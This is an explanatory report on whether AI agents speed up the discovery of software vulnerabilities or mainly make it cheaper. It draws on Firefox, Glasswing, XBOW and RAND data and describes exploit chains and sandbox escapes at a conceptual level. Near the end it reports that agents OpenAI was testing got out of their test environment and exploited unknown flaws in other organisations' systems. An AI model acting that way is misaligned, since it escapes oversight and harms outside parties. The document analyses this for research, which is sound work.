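# Does AI speed up the discovery of software vulnerabilities, or mainly make known kinds of attack cheaper?

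## What is the disagreement about?

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that someone can use to break its security, for example by crashing the program, reading data it should protect, or taking over the machine it runs on. Specialists have hunted for such flaws for decades, some to get them repaired and some to break in. Since about 2025, AI systems based on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have done a growing part of this work with little human help. Few security researchers dispute that, but they disagree about whether AI is speeding up discovery. Some think it is, with AI finding and using flaws that skilled people had overlooked for years. Others think good attackers could already do all of this, and that AI has mainly made it cheaper by taking over the tedious part.

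Some of the disagreement arises because people on both sides use words like "bug", "exploit" and "chain" loosely. Following one flaw from start to finish helps clarify these terms.

### From a bug to an installed update

A bug is any mistake that makes a program behave in a way its makers did not intend. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities, because nobody can gain anything from them, but they can become vulnerabilities later. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, by Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic (2026), describes an example in FFmpeg, a video library that most large video services use. A harmless bug entered the code in 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found it 16 years later.

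In August 2026, the security company XBOW used a flaw in Crashpad, the part of Google's Chrome browser that deals with crashes, in an attack its researchers built with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model. When researchers first report a flaw like this, they have only a suspicion and some evidence. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) calls this a candidate report and reserves the term "accepted vulnerability" for a finding that the software's maintainer, or the security team in charge, has confirmed as a genuine security issue. Google confirmed the Crashpad flaw, but many candidates are not confirmed. The confirmed share is the fraction of candidates that a maintainer or an independent reviewer accepts as real. Without that figure, readers can learn little from a headline about thousands of AI-found bugs.

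Confirmed flaws often get a number in a public catalogue called the CVE list. The Crashpad flaw is CVE-2026-78952, but another flaw in the same XBOW attack has no confirmed number of its own, so catalogue counts are an imperfect guide to how many flaws people find.

The Crashpad flaw alone was not much use to someone attacking through a web page. Chrome runs web pages inside two nested sandboxes, barriers that keep a hacked page away from the rest of the computer. An attacker had to get through the inner one before Crashpad offered a way past the outer one. So XBOW combined the flaw with one in Chrome's JavaScript engine and another in the code that decodes animated images. A user then only had to load a web page for the attacker's code to run on a Windows computer. An exploit is a program or an input that makes use of a vulnerability, and an exploit chain like this one uses several vulnerabilities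 together to get access or control that none of them gives alone. Google paid XBOW $250,000 for the chain, the top reward in its programme.

A zero-day is a flaw with no fix, usually because the maker does not know about it. A fix turns it into an n-day, a vulnerability that its finder has disclosed or its maker has fixed but that is still present on machines nobody has updated. Google released a fix for Crashpad on August 25 and one for the JavaScript engine on September 3, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). Chrome downloads updates automatically, but they take effect only when the browser restarts, so users stay exposed until they restart it.

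Attackers can also study a fix and work backwards to the flaw. The time to exploit is the time between a vulnerability's disclosure or fix and the first known attack that uses it. The Crashpad flaw has no time to exploit because, by XBOW's account, nobody ever used the chain's flaws against Chrome users. Elze (2026) points out in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing* that many bugs never matter in a real break-in, because attackers cannot reach them or have easier ways in.

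### Two meanings of "chaining"

Security people also use "chain" to mean an intrusion chain, the series of steps in a break-in across a network. For example, an attacker logs in with a stolen password, finds a badly configured server, gains administrator rights there and copies the files. An intrusion chain may involve exploits at one or more steps, or none at all.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a 32-step simulated attack of this kind, from first reconnaissance of a company's network to full control of it. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, according to a sponsored post on the blog of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

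Writers on AI and security move between the two senses without saying so. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier, Adkins and Evron, 2025) is about intrusions when it warns that agents can chain the parts of a cyber operation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) is discussing software flaws when it explains that what worried Anthropic most about Mythos Preview was its ability to turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and combine them into a complete attack.

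Skilled people could already do both kinds of chaining, but one is much harder. Ransomware gangs string together the steps of an intrusion all the time, while very few teams could ever build a full exploit chain for Chrome, and it took them months. An AI system that is good at one of these tasks may be poor at the other.

### Agents and harnesses

An AI agent is a language model that plans and carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a debugger. To find a vulnerability, it reads code, guesses where a flaw might be, runs the program to test the guess, and starts again if the guess was wrong. The software around the model, called the harness, gives it tools, divides the work among many copies of it, and checks their results. Pesoli and colleagues argue that the capability worth measuring is what this whole pipeline can do, not whether the model alone reports a bug.

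People are often also part of the pipeline. At XBOW, according to The Hacker News, the agents searched Chrome's source code, tested ideas and drafted the exploit. People chose what to attack, gave the agents background, questioned their results and decided which parts went into the final chain. It is therefore fair to credit the exploit either to AI or to experts using AI.

### The two views

According to the speed-up view, AI substantially accelerates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities, and finds flaws that people had missed. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, by Thomas and Erin Ptacek (2026), is one of the strongest statements of this view. The Ptaceks argue that good engineering was never software's only protection. Very few people had the skill to attack it, and they focused on browsers and phones, which offered prestige and money. Routers, printers and the machines in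 a regional hospital got little expert attention. Because an agent does not get bored and can try everything, the Ptaceks expect this protection to disappear and agents to replace most human vulnerability research. Carlini and colleagues also support the speed-up view, reporting that Mythos Preview, when a user directed it to, found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. They were describing their own employer's model, which is a reason to look for outside confirmation.

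According to the cost view, AI mainly makes it cheaper to do what skilled attackers could already do, including chaining exploits. Justin Elze, who writes for the security consultancy TrustedSec, calls systems like Mythos "meaningful acceleration layers on top of offensive workflows that already existed". In his view, they save labour and shorten the path from an interesting bug to a usable one but do not replace human skill, and most organisations still get hacked through stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws they had not fixed. Pesoli and colleagues argue that a language model makes it cheap to read unfamiliar code and produce candidate reports, but that a finished exploit chain still costs more than running the model. The time of the people who check reports and ship repairs then becomes the scarce resource.

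The two camps disagree less than their headlines suggest. Elze says that anyone who denies Mythos is impressive is "coping". The Ptaceks' main argument is about the price of expert attention, which they think is falling to almost nothing. They also report a doubt from the person they consider the smartest vulnerability researcher they know. This researcher expects agents to produce working zero-days in practically everything, but sees these as only variations on well-documented themes, and is not sure that agents can rediscover the many techniques that have never been published. It is hard to place this researcher in either camp. The camps still disagree about whether anything besides the price has changed, and by how much.

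### Four measures

Four measures make the question easier to test. Speed is the time from the start of the work to the result. Cost is the money and expert hours the work takes. Reach is the ability to find vulnerabilities that skilled people had missed. Access is about who can do the work at all.

AI agents can make a search faster without making it cheaper, because many runs can happen at once. People tend to treat speed and cost as one thing, since with human labour they usually change together. In an invented example, a search needs 1,000 agent runs, each of which takes an hour and costs $20. The search costs $20,000 whether the runs happen one after another, which takes about six weeks, or all at once, which takes an hour.

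| Invented example | Elapsed time | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 agents at the same time | 1 hour | $20,000 |
| One agent, one run after another | 1,000 hours, about 42 days | $20,000 |
| 1,000 agents at the same time, at half the price per run | 1 hour | $10,000 |

The search in the second row is a thousand times faster than in the top row, but no cheaper. In the bottom row it costs less than in the top row, with no gain in speed. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that the search yields 100 candidate reports and that a person needs two hours to check each. Checking them all adds 200 hours, or five working weeks for one reviewer, however many agents ran at once.

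A real case looks much like the top row. In November 2026, OpenAI's automated pipeline produced 948 working exploits for Linux in a 30-hour run, each of which gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The work cost $1.2 million, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026). That is roughly $1,270 per exploit, which is cheap, but most criminals and most software projects could not pay the total.

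XBOW's Chrome chain seems to have been both faster and cheaper to develop with AI. Dolan-Gavitt (2026) estimates in *Zero to Calc in Six Days* that before language models, a team of four would have needed six to nine months, or 24 to 36 months of expert labour. The chain that won the reward took six days and about $40,000 in AI charges. However, the $40,000 excludes salaries, and the six days exclude months of earlier practice, including a previous full chain that took two months. The figure for a human team is also a practitioner's estimate, and nobody ran the two side by side.

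AI can let more people find vulnerabilities even where it hardly lowers the cost of finding them. Otto (2026), a journalist with no coding experience, describes in *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before* how six hours with two free AI models turned up a critical flaw in an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites use. An expert might have been faster, but Otto could not have found the flaw without AI. Schneier (2026), in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, sees such cases as part of an older trend. The "script kiddies" of the 1990s ran attack tools they did not understand, so their ability already exceeded their skill, and AI widens that gap. However, a WordPress add-on is a much easier target than Chrome, so one novice's success with it is little evidence about Chrome.

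### What each view predicts

| Measure | Speed-up view | Cost view |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Elapsed time falls steeply at every stage, including the parts of exploit writing that used to need rare expertise | Elapsed time falls mostly in search and routine work; hard targets, checking and repair stay slow |
| Cost | Cost falls, for finished exploits as well as for reports | Cost falls, and this is the main effect; the saving shrinks once someone pays for checking and fixing |
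| Reach | Agents find serious flaws in code that experts and good tools had already searched hard | Agents find mostly familiar kinds of flaw, in places where nobody had spent the effort |
| Access | People without training do work that only specialists could do | Novices manage the easier targets; the best results still need experts in charge |

Evidence that costs have fallen does little to settle the disagreement, because costs would fall under either view. Evidence about speed helps somewhat more if it covers the difficult stages as well as the search. Evidence about wider access could support either view, depending on how hard a target novices can manage.

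The two views differ most clearly on reach, meaning whether AI can find flaws that people could not, and this is also the hardest difference to measure. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw's age shows only that nobody had found and reported it, so people might still have been able to find it. The find strongly supports the speed-up view if dozens of experts had examined that code with good tools, but if hardly anyone had looked, AI's ability to read a lot of code cheaply would explain it just as well. Carlini and colleagues have a better example in the FFmpeg flaw, because testers had spent years fuzzing that library, which means feeding it huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. Judging a claim about reach therefore requires some knowledge of who had searched the code before, and with what tools.

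## What could skilled people and older tools do before AI agents?

The view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper depends on the claim that skilled people could already find serious flaws and combine them into working attacks. The public record supports this claim, at least for browsers and phones.

### Exploit chains that people built

In early 2019, Google discovered a small number of hacked websites that attacked the iPhone of anyone who visited them. Beer (2019) analyzed the attacks for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-days so that makers can fix them. The attackers had five separate exploit chains, which used 14 vulnerabilities in total. Seven were in the phone's web browser, five were in the kernel (the core of the operating system), and two let code escape from a sandbox. The chains covered almost every version of the iPhone's software from iOS 10 to iOS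 12, and Beer concluded that one group had kept up the attacks for at least two years. The sites drew thousands of visitors a week. Part of at least one chain was still a zero-day when Google found it, and Apple released a fix six days after Google's report.

The size and budget of that group are unknown, but hacking contests give a better idea of the work involved. At Pwn2Own, researchers win prizes for breaking into widely used products. In March 2020, three researchers from Georgia Tech won $70,000 there by combining six vulnerabilities to get from Apple's Safari browser to full control of a Mac (Childs 2020, *Pwn2Own 2020*). Preparation took one month, according to the team's slides, *Compromising the macOS Kernel through Safari by Chaining Six Vulnerabilities* (Jin, Lim and colleagues). The three were new to Pwn2Own, but their team had won another major hacking contest in 2018, and one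 member had already found a way out of Safari's sandbox. They also reused techniques that other researchers had published.

Some people built exploits alone. Beer (2020) spent six months at home building one that took complete control of any iPhone within radio range and could spread from phone to phone.

Dolan-Gavitt estimates that a full Chrome chain built without AI would take 24 to 36 person-months. The Georgia Tech chain took three or four person-months, but it targeted Safari in 2020 rather than Chrome in 2026, so the estimate may still be right for Chrome. Human times clearly vary a lot with the target and the team. Measuring how much AI speeds up the work therefore requires a human figure for the same target.

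Attackers also do not have to build an exploit chain to use one, so more people could attack phones with these chains than could make them. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) describes an iPhone kit containing five full chains, for iOS 13 to iOS 17.2.1. In December 2025 the kit appeared on a cluster of fake Chinese websites, most of them about finance. This was the third time researchers had seen its code in use.

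### One team's records

Teams that develop exploits for governments rarely let outsiders see their records. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research institute RAND, uses the records of one private team, called BUSBY in the study. The data covers 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for products from 64 vendors. Almost half of the exploits are for Microsoft products or Linux.

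BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable vulnerability into a fully working exploit. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and about a tenth took more than 90 days. The slowest took 955 days, partly because the exploit had to work reliably. BUSBY did not record how long it searched before finding each flaw, so Ablon and Bogart asked other people in the business and estimated an average of about a month.

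Ablon and Bogart then made a rough estimate of the labour cost of an exploit. A developer earning $150,000 a year costs an employer about $210,000 with overheads, or $805 a day over 261 working days. A month of searching and 22 days of development come to about 37 working days, so one exploit costs roughly $30,000 in labour. This excludes equipment and, more importantly, searches that found nothing. Even so, they concluded in 2017 that any serious attacker could get an affordable zero-day for almost any target, which is about as strong a statement of the cost view's premise as anyone has made.

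BUSBY's zero-days also stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years between the team finding them and someone else making them public. A quarter lasted less than about 18 months, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. More than half were still unknown to the public in March 2016. An AI system that is the first to report a very old flaw, such as the 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, may not have been the first to find it, because teams like BUSBY do not report what they find.

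### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The RAND study's best-known result is that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in BUSBY's stockpile in a typical year. This rediscovery rate was under 1% over any 90 days and about 40% over the whole 14 years.

The low rate helps justify the common industry practice of telling a product's maker about a flaw privately and allowing 90 days for a fix before publishing the details. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) cite the 5.7% figure in *SoK* and point out that this practice assumes discoveries are rare, so nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

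It is probably too low, though. Ablon and Bogart's own analysis of lifetimes points to a higher one. They fitted a model in which a flaw runs the same risk of exposure every year. In that model, an average life of 6.9 years means that the share of surviving flaws that become public each year is

1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%.

At least part of the gap arises because the two calculations cover different flaws. The 5.7% is a share of the whole stockpile, including flaws whose status was uncertain and flaws in abandoned products, which nobody was likely to fix. The lifetime analysis leaves out both groups. Neither figure includes cases where a second team found a flaw and also kept it secret.

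Two or more parties had independently discovered 15% to 20% of the vulnerabilities in a separate dataset of more than 4,300, described in *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (Schneier, 2017). Some of the remaining difference may be real, since private teams and public bug hunters tend to look for different flaws with different techniques.

These rates all come from people searching in their own ways. Ablon and Bogart note that even deeply buried flaws could have a high rediscovery rate if many researchers used the same techniques. Thousands of people running the same few AI models might search in nearly the same way, so the old rates are a poor guide to rediscovery now.

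### What the highest prices pay for

Exploits were expensive, judging by what companies offered to pay for them. In 2024 one buyer, Crowdfense, advertised up to $7 million for a chain of exploits that takes over an iPhone without any action by its owner, according to SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. It offered up to $5 million for the Android equivalent and $2 million to $3 million for a Chrome chain. Pesoli and colleagues give a range of $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days.

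These prices cover more than finding a bug. Crowdfense considers only fully functional exploits. Pesoli and colleagues explain that the highest prices go to chains that work remotely on many versions of a product, succeed reliably and are hard to detect. The buyer also pays for exclusivity, because if the seller told Apple about the flaws too, Apple would fix them and the chain would soon be worth very little.

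Prices were far lower for less exclusive or less finished goods. Ablon and Bogart reported that most exploits sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000 and that even full iPhone chains rarely reached $1 million. Companies paid an average of $300 to $650 for flaws reported through bounty platforms. Google's $250,000 reward for XBOW's Chrome chain was only about a tenth of what Crowdfense had offered for a Chrome chain two years earlier, but Google was buying the information to destroy the chain's value.

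Advertised prices are also only offers, and nobody outside the trade knows how many sales take place at those prices. People in the business told Ablon and Bogart that sellers and brokers often exaggerate their prices in public. Operation Zero, a Russian buyer, advertised up to $20 million for chains of phone exploits in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with Crowdfense's figures if both reflect actual market prices.

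The trend in exploit prices is more informative than their level. In 2019 the broker Zerodium raised its top price for a zero-click iPhone exploit from $1.5 million to $2 million. In *Prices for Zero-Day Exploits Are Rising*, Schneier took this as a sign that demand was growing and reliable attacks were becoming harder. Crowdfense's highest advertised price rose from $3 million in 2019 to $9 million in 2024. Pesoli and colleagues cite people in the trade who attribute the increase to exploitation becoming more complex and time-consuming. Attacks on the best-protected products therefore seem to have been getting more expensive before AI agents arrived, and a claim that AI has made them cheaper should allow for that trend.

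Prices will not necessarily follow production costs either. In Pesoli and colleagues' model, the price of an exploit also depends on how useful it is to the buyer, how scarce it is, the legal risk, and whether there is an easier way to reach the same goal. AI could halve the cost of producing an exploit chain without halving its price.

### Automatic bug-finding before language models

People had been automating part of the search for vulnerabilities since 1990, when Barton Miller and colleagues proposed fuzzing, according to *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025). Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to fuzz important open-source software continuously. By Google's count, it had helped find and fix more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects by August 2023. A similar Google system, syzbot, has reported thousands of bugs in the Linux kernel.

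So machines could already find vulnerabilities in bulk without a language model, but each new one was harder to find. Böhme and Falk measured this in *Fuzzing* (2020), using more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. They found that twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time, but that finding more bugs in the same time requires exponentially more machines. Reid (2020), in reading notes also titled *Fuzzing*, quotes their comparison with collecting baseball cards, where the first few are easy to get but each new card takes longer to turn up.

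Suppose one machine finds ten bugs in 24 hours, and finding each additional bug in that time requires doubling the number of machines. Then *m* machines find 10 + log₂ *m* bugs in 24 hours.

| Machines (invented example) | Time to find the first ten bugs | Bugs found in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 hours | 10 |
| 2 | 12 hours | 11 |
| 32 | 45 minutes | 15 |
| 1,024 | 84 seconds | 20 |
| 1,048,576 | less than a tenth of a second | 30 |

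A fuzzer finds bugs largely by chance. It soon finds the bugs that are easy to trigger, but the inputs that trigger the remaining ones are rarer. If the next bug is half as likely to show up on any one try, the fuzzer needs about twice as many tries to find it.

*UltraFuzz* (2020) challenges this result. In its experiments, doubling the number of machines can more than double the speed when they share work efficiently, which the paper suggests might threaten the law. Fuzzing would then need fewer machines, but this would not by itself remove the exponential growth. If the speed rose with the number of machines to the power of 1.5, each new bug in the example would need about 1.6 times as many machines instead of twice as many. Thirty bugs would then take roughly 10,000 machines, which is far fewer than a million but still a lot for 20 extra bugs.

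A more important limit is that Böhme and Falk's result applies to running more copies of the same fuzzer. A different tool may easily find bugs that fuzzer almost never hits, and people reading the code were another alternative. The Georgia Tech team found several bugs by fuzzing but could exploit none of them, and most of the team's useful findings came from manual analysis. Ablon and Bogart similarly report that fuzzers mostly find flaws near the surface, sometimes within seconds, while people who read the code find deeper ones but may need weeks or months. They cite a study in which researchers planted vulnerabilities in a product and fuzzers found fewer than 2% of them.

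The FFmpeg flaw is good evidence that Mythos Preview can find flaws that fuzzers cannot, and it is one of the better arguments for the speed-up view. Skilled people could also find such flaws before AI agents, which weakens that argument.

### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest in which seven automated systems had to find flaws in programs, prove they could exploit them, and repair them without human help. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won the contest and $2 million. It combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, a method that treats a program's input as an unknown and calculates which values would make the program reach a particular part of its code.

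The organisers had written the programs specially for the event and ran them on a simplified operating system, so Mayhem's task was far easier than attacking a browser. Immediately afterwards, Mayhem competed against human teams in the hacking contest at the DEF CON conference and came last.

The contest showed that a machine could find flaws, exploit them and repair them on its own, so that part of what AI agents do is not new. Mayhem could not do this on the large, messy programs that people use every day, which is roughly what DARPA asked of entrants in its later AI Cyber Challenge.

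### What remained scarce

The work that nobody had automated depended on a few people. Three of the 21 researchers in BUSBY's records produced 92 of the roughly 200 exploits credited to individuals. Another team told Ablon and Bogart that each of its researchers delivered about four finished exploits a year. Lbath and colleagues note that automated tools raised so many false alarms that human experts still had to check the candidate bugs, prove that they mattered and write the repairs.

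Better organisation could make this expertise somewhat more productive. *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, a 2020 study of teams looking for bugs, replaced "intricate, manual work" with a kind of assembly line and found that teams did better when they first looked broadly across many targets. *Fuzzing at Scale* (2024) argues that automated tools also find bugs faster when computing time is spread over many programs, because returns on each program diminish, but that this may leave the deeper bugs undiscovered. If the Ptaceks are right that the best human researchers were mostly busy with browsers and phones, few people were looking for deeper flaws in most other software.

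It is unclear how many such flaws exist. Lbath and colleagues cite one study that found no clear sign of vulnerabilities running out in mature software, and another that found them declining in OpenBSD after years of audits. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that a low rediscovery rate could mean either that flaws are plentiful or that they are very hard to find.

Skilled people could already carry out complex attacks before AI agents, which supports the view that AI mainly makes known kinds of attack cheaper. Three students combined six flaws in Safari and macOS in 2020, so a chain of three Chrome flaws is not a new kind of achievement. Some of the acceleration in real attacks also came before AI agents, since the time to exploit was already falling before 2024. But the history gives less support to the claim that AI only makes this work cheaper. BUSBY's records show about 15 exploits a year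 over 14 years. If the main limit was the time of a few experts, making the work cheaper could reveal many more flaws, even if those experts could have found each one.

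## Do AI agents find vulnerabilities faster, or find ones that people missed?

An increase in the number of vulnerabilities found is good evidence that discovery has become faster, but weaker evidence that AI finds flaws people could not, since more searching alone could explain the increase. The source of the figures also matters, because many come from companies that build or sell the AI models.

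### The first agents

Google's Big Sleep agent reported zero-days in real software as early as 2024. Lbath and colleagues count it among the first systems that could plan a whole search rather than only carry out steps a person had specified. Big Sleep was accurate but found few flaws. By the end of October 2026, its public tracker listed 87 reports, and maintainers had fixed 82 of the flaws. Project Zero, Google's team of human researchers, reported 376 in the three years from 2019 to 2021. By these numbers, the agent found fewer flaws per year than Project Zero, though the two probably chose different targets.

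DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, required automated systems to find and repair flaws in real open-source projects, instead of the specially written programs used in 2016. The organisers planted vulnerabilities in these projects, so Lbath and colleagues treat the results as benchmark evidence and not as discoveries. Because the organisers know how many flaws they planted, they can count the ones a system misses, which nobody can do for a program like Firefox.

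Mozilla had already tried older models, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, on high-risk parts of the Firefox browser. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), these models raised too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. This changed when harnesses let a model build and run its own tests.

### Firefox before and after

Firefox is one of the best places to look for an effect because Mozilla has published monthly figures from before and after it began using agents.

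Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security*, describe the first campaign, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model reproduced a high percentage of known vulnerabilities from older versions of Firefox, but those flaws could have been in its training data. The researchers therefore asked it for new flaws in the current version, beginning with the part of the browser that runs JavaScript. It reported the first one after 20 minutes. While the researchers checked and submitted that one, it produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks the team scanned nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those high-severity. Anthropic says 22 is more than were reported from all sources combined in any single month of 2025.

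Pesoli and colleagues calculate that 19.6% of the reports were confirmed as vulnerabilities, or about one in five. Mozilla had encouraged Anthropic to send everything in bulk, including crashes that might have nothing to do with security. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 were real bugs, and according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Mozilla fixed more than 100 bugs that Claude had found. The share is therefore low because few of the crashes mattered for security, not because the model reported bugs that didn't exist.

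Mozilla then built its own harness on top of its fuzzing system and ran it first with Opus 4.6 and later with Mythos Preview. Through 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month. The monthly number rose to between 60 and 70 in February and March 2026, and to 423 in April. Mozilla breaks down the April figure by source, but three of the groups total 111 bugs, and it says only that each makes up roughly a third of them.

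| How someone found the bug | Fixes in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same harness | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other techniques | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

At the 2025 rate, Mozilla would have needed nine to 14 months to find and fix 271 bugs. Its work with Anthropic had begun only in February, so the search went much faster than before.

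The model was not solely responsible for the April fixes. Fuzzing and other techniques led to about 37 of them, more than the usual monthly total in 2025, and outsiders reported another 41. Some of those outsiders may have used AI too. Mozilla was also putting far more effort into security than usual, and more than 100 people contributed code to the work.

The gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is also smaller than the Firefox results imply. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos Preview found over ten times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had, but it also had a better harness, and Mozilla credits both. A test by Carlini and colleagues comes closer to isolating the model. They ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in open-source projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection, which Google already fuzzes continuously, and graded the resulting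 crashes on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each caused 150 to 175 crashes at the lowest grade and about 100 at the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 at those two grades, two to four times as many as either older model, depending on whether the older models' counts for the two grades overlap. Crashes in small libraries differ from flaws in a browser, but the test suggests that much of the tenfold increase at Mozilla came from the harness and the extra effort.

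Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs high-severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. It gives the high rating to crashes that reveal a dangerous kind of memory error. It generally does not build an exploit to test the bug, so a high rating does not mean that anyone has shown how to attack Firefox with it.

### Project Glasswing

Unlike Firefox, most open-source software has no large professional security team. Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, covers far more open-source software than Firefox alone. It gave about 50 partner organisations early access to Mythos Preview, and Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

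By late May, these scans had produced 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities, of which the model rated 6,202 high or critical in severity. Six outside security firms, or in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Maintainers were used to a much lower share of reports being confirmed. Lbath and colleagues put that share at about 5% in 2025 for curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose maintainer was receiving many worthless AI-written reports.

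Anthropic (2026) has kept updating these figures on a public dashboard. By 2 November, its models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities, and the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 they had reviewed (94.2%). The totals combine Mythos Preview with other models of the same class and with ordinary Claude models, so they do not show whether the newer models find more.

The firms had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates, and they give priority to those that look most serious, so the confirmed share of the rest could be quite different. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) counts duplicates as confirmed in its true positive rate, along with real bugs that the maintainer will probably not fix, for example because attackers cannot normally reach the code. In November, Anthropic lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported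 duplicated one another. By then, it had sent maintainers 5,087 findings, 3,225 of them without an independent check.

The model's severity ratings look less reliable than its ability to tell whether a bug is real. In April, Carlini and colleagues wrote that expert contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. In the larger sample from May, however, reviewers kept only 62.4% of the findings in the high or critical range. Maintainers were stricter still. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that, among findings assessed by both the model and the maintainer, the model rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

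Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, also doubts the share of findings that Anthropic describes as real. About five months into the project, Anthropic's public ledger contained 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. Withdrawals are an imperfect measure of false findings, because editing an entry's details creates a new entry and Anthropic withdraws the old one. More direct evidence comes from curl, whose maintainer received five findings from Mythos Preview. One was a vulnerability, one was an ordinary bug and three were false alarms. Five findings are too few to contradict a result based on thousands, but they show that the average may not hold for a program that many people have already searched.

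In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was pleased that the project was finding vulnerabilities but thought there was "something fishy about the data", and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that have no fix yet. It also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can later check that the details have not changed. Until it releases those details, outsiders have to rely on Anthropic and the firms it pays.

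The partners' results are harder to check. Anthropic reports that they found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities in the first month, and that several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which provides security and delivery services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. The partners know their own earlier rates, so their reports are some evidence of speed, but Anthropic did not publish the counts from before and after.

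### A map of what agents can do

Each of these campaigns measured success differently. Lbath and colleagues put such results on a common scale by grading every system's autonomy and correctness in each of four tasks: finding vulnerabilities, confirming them, writing fixes and checking fixes.

The autonomy scale is based on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, and each level depends on how much of the work a person still has to do. At A0 the system contributes nothing, and at A1 it only gives advice. The table shows when systems first reached the higher levels for finding vulnerabilities in real software. Its last column covers open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

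| Level | What the system does | First shown | First shown with an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | Carries out specific steps that a person sets | January 2024 | July 2024 |
| A3 | Plans and runs the whole search, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck | October 2024 | November 2025 |
| A4 | Completes the search on a given target without human help | June 2025 | April 2026 |
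| A5 | Chooses its own targets and works on many of them over long periods | July 2026 | Not yet |

The A5 entry comes from an accident in which agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and, over days to weeks, found and exploited previously unknown vulnerabilities in other organisations' systems.

Correctness is the share of a system's results that hold up when the maintainer, the vendor or an independent reviewer checks them. At C0, most results fail this check, and Lbath and colleagues do not count the system's autonomy level. At C1, most hold up. At C2, they hold up as often as an expert's, or about nine times in ten if nobody has published a rate for experts. C3 is the most relevant grade because it requires expert accuracy in code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years.

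Agents working without human help reached C1 in June 2025. Companies on HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, judged 72% of 886 closed reports from XBOW's agent to be genuine. But XBOW's staff reviewed the reports before submitting them, and excluding this result would move the date to August 2025. Also in August 2025, a system that searched Android apps reached C2, with 97% of its findings confirmed. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, reached C3 in May 2026. Unattended discovery was therefore already accurate on at least some kinds of target before Mythos Preview appeared.

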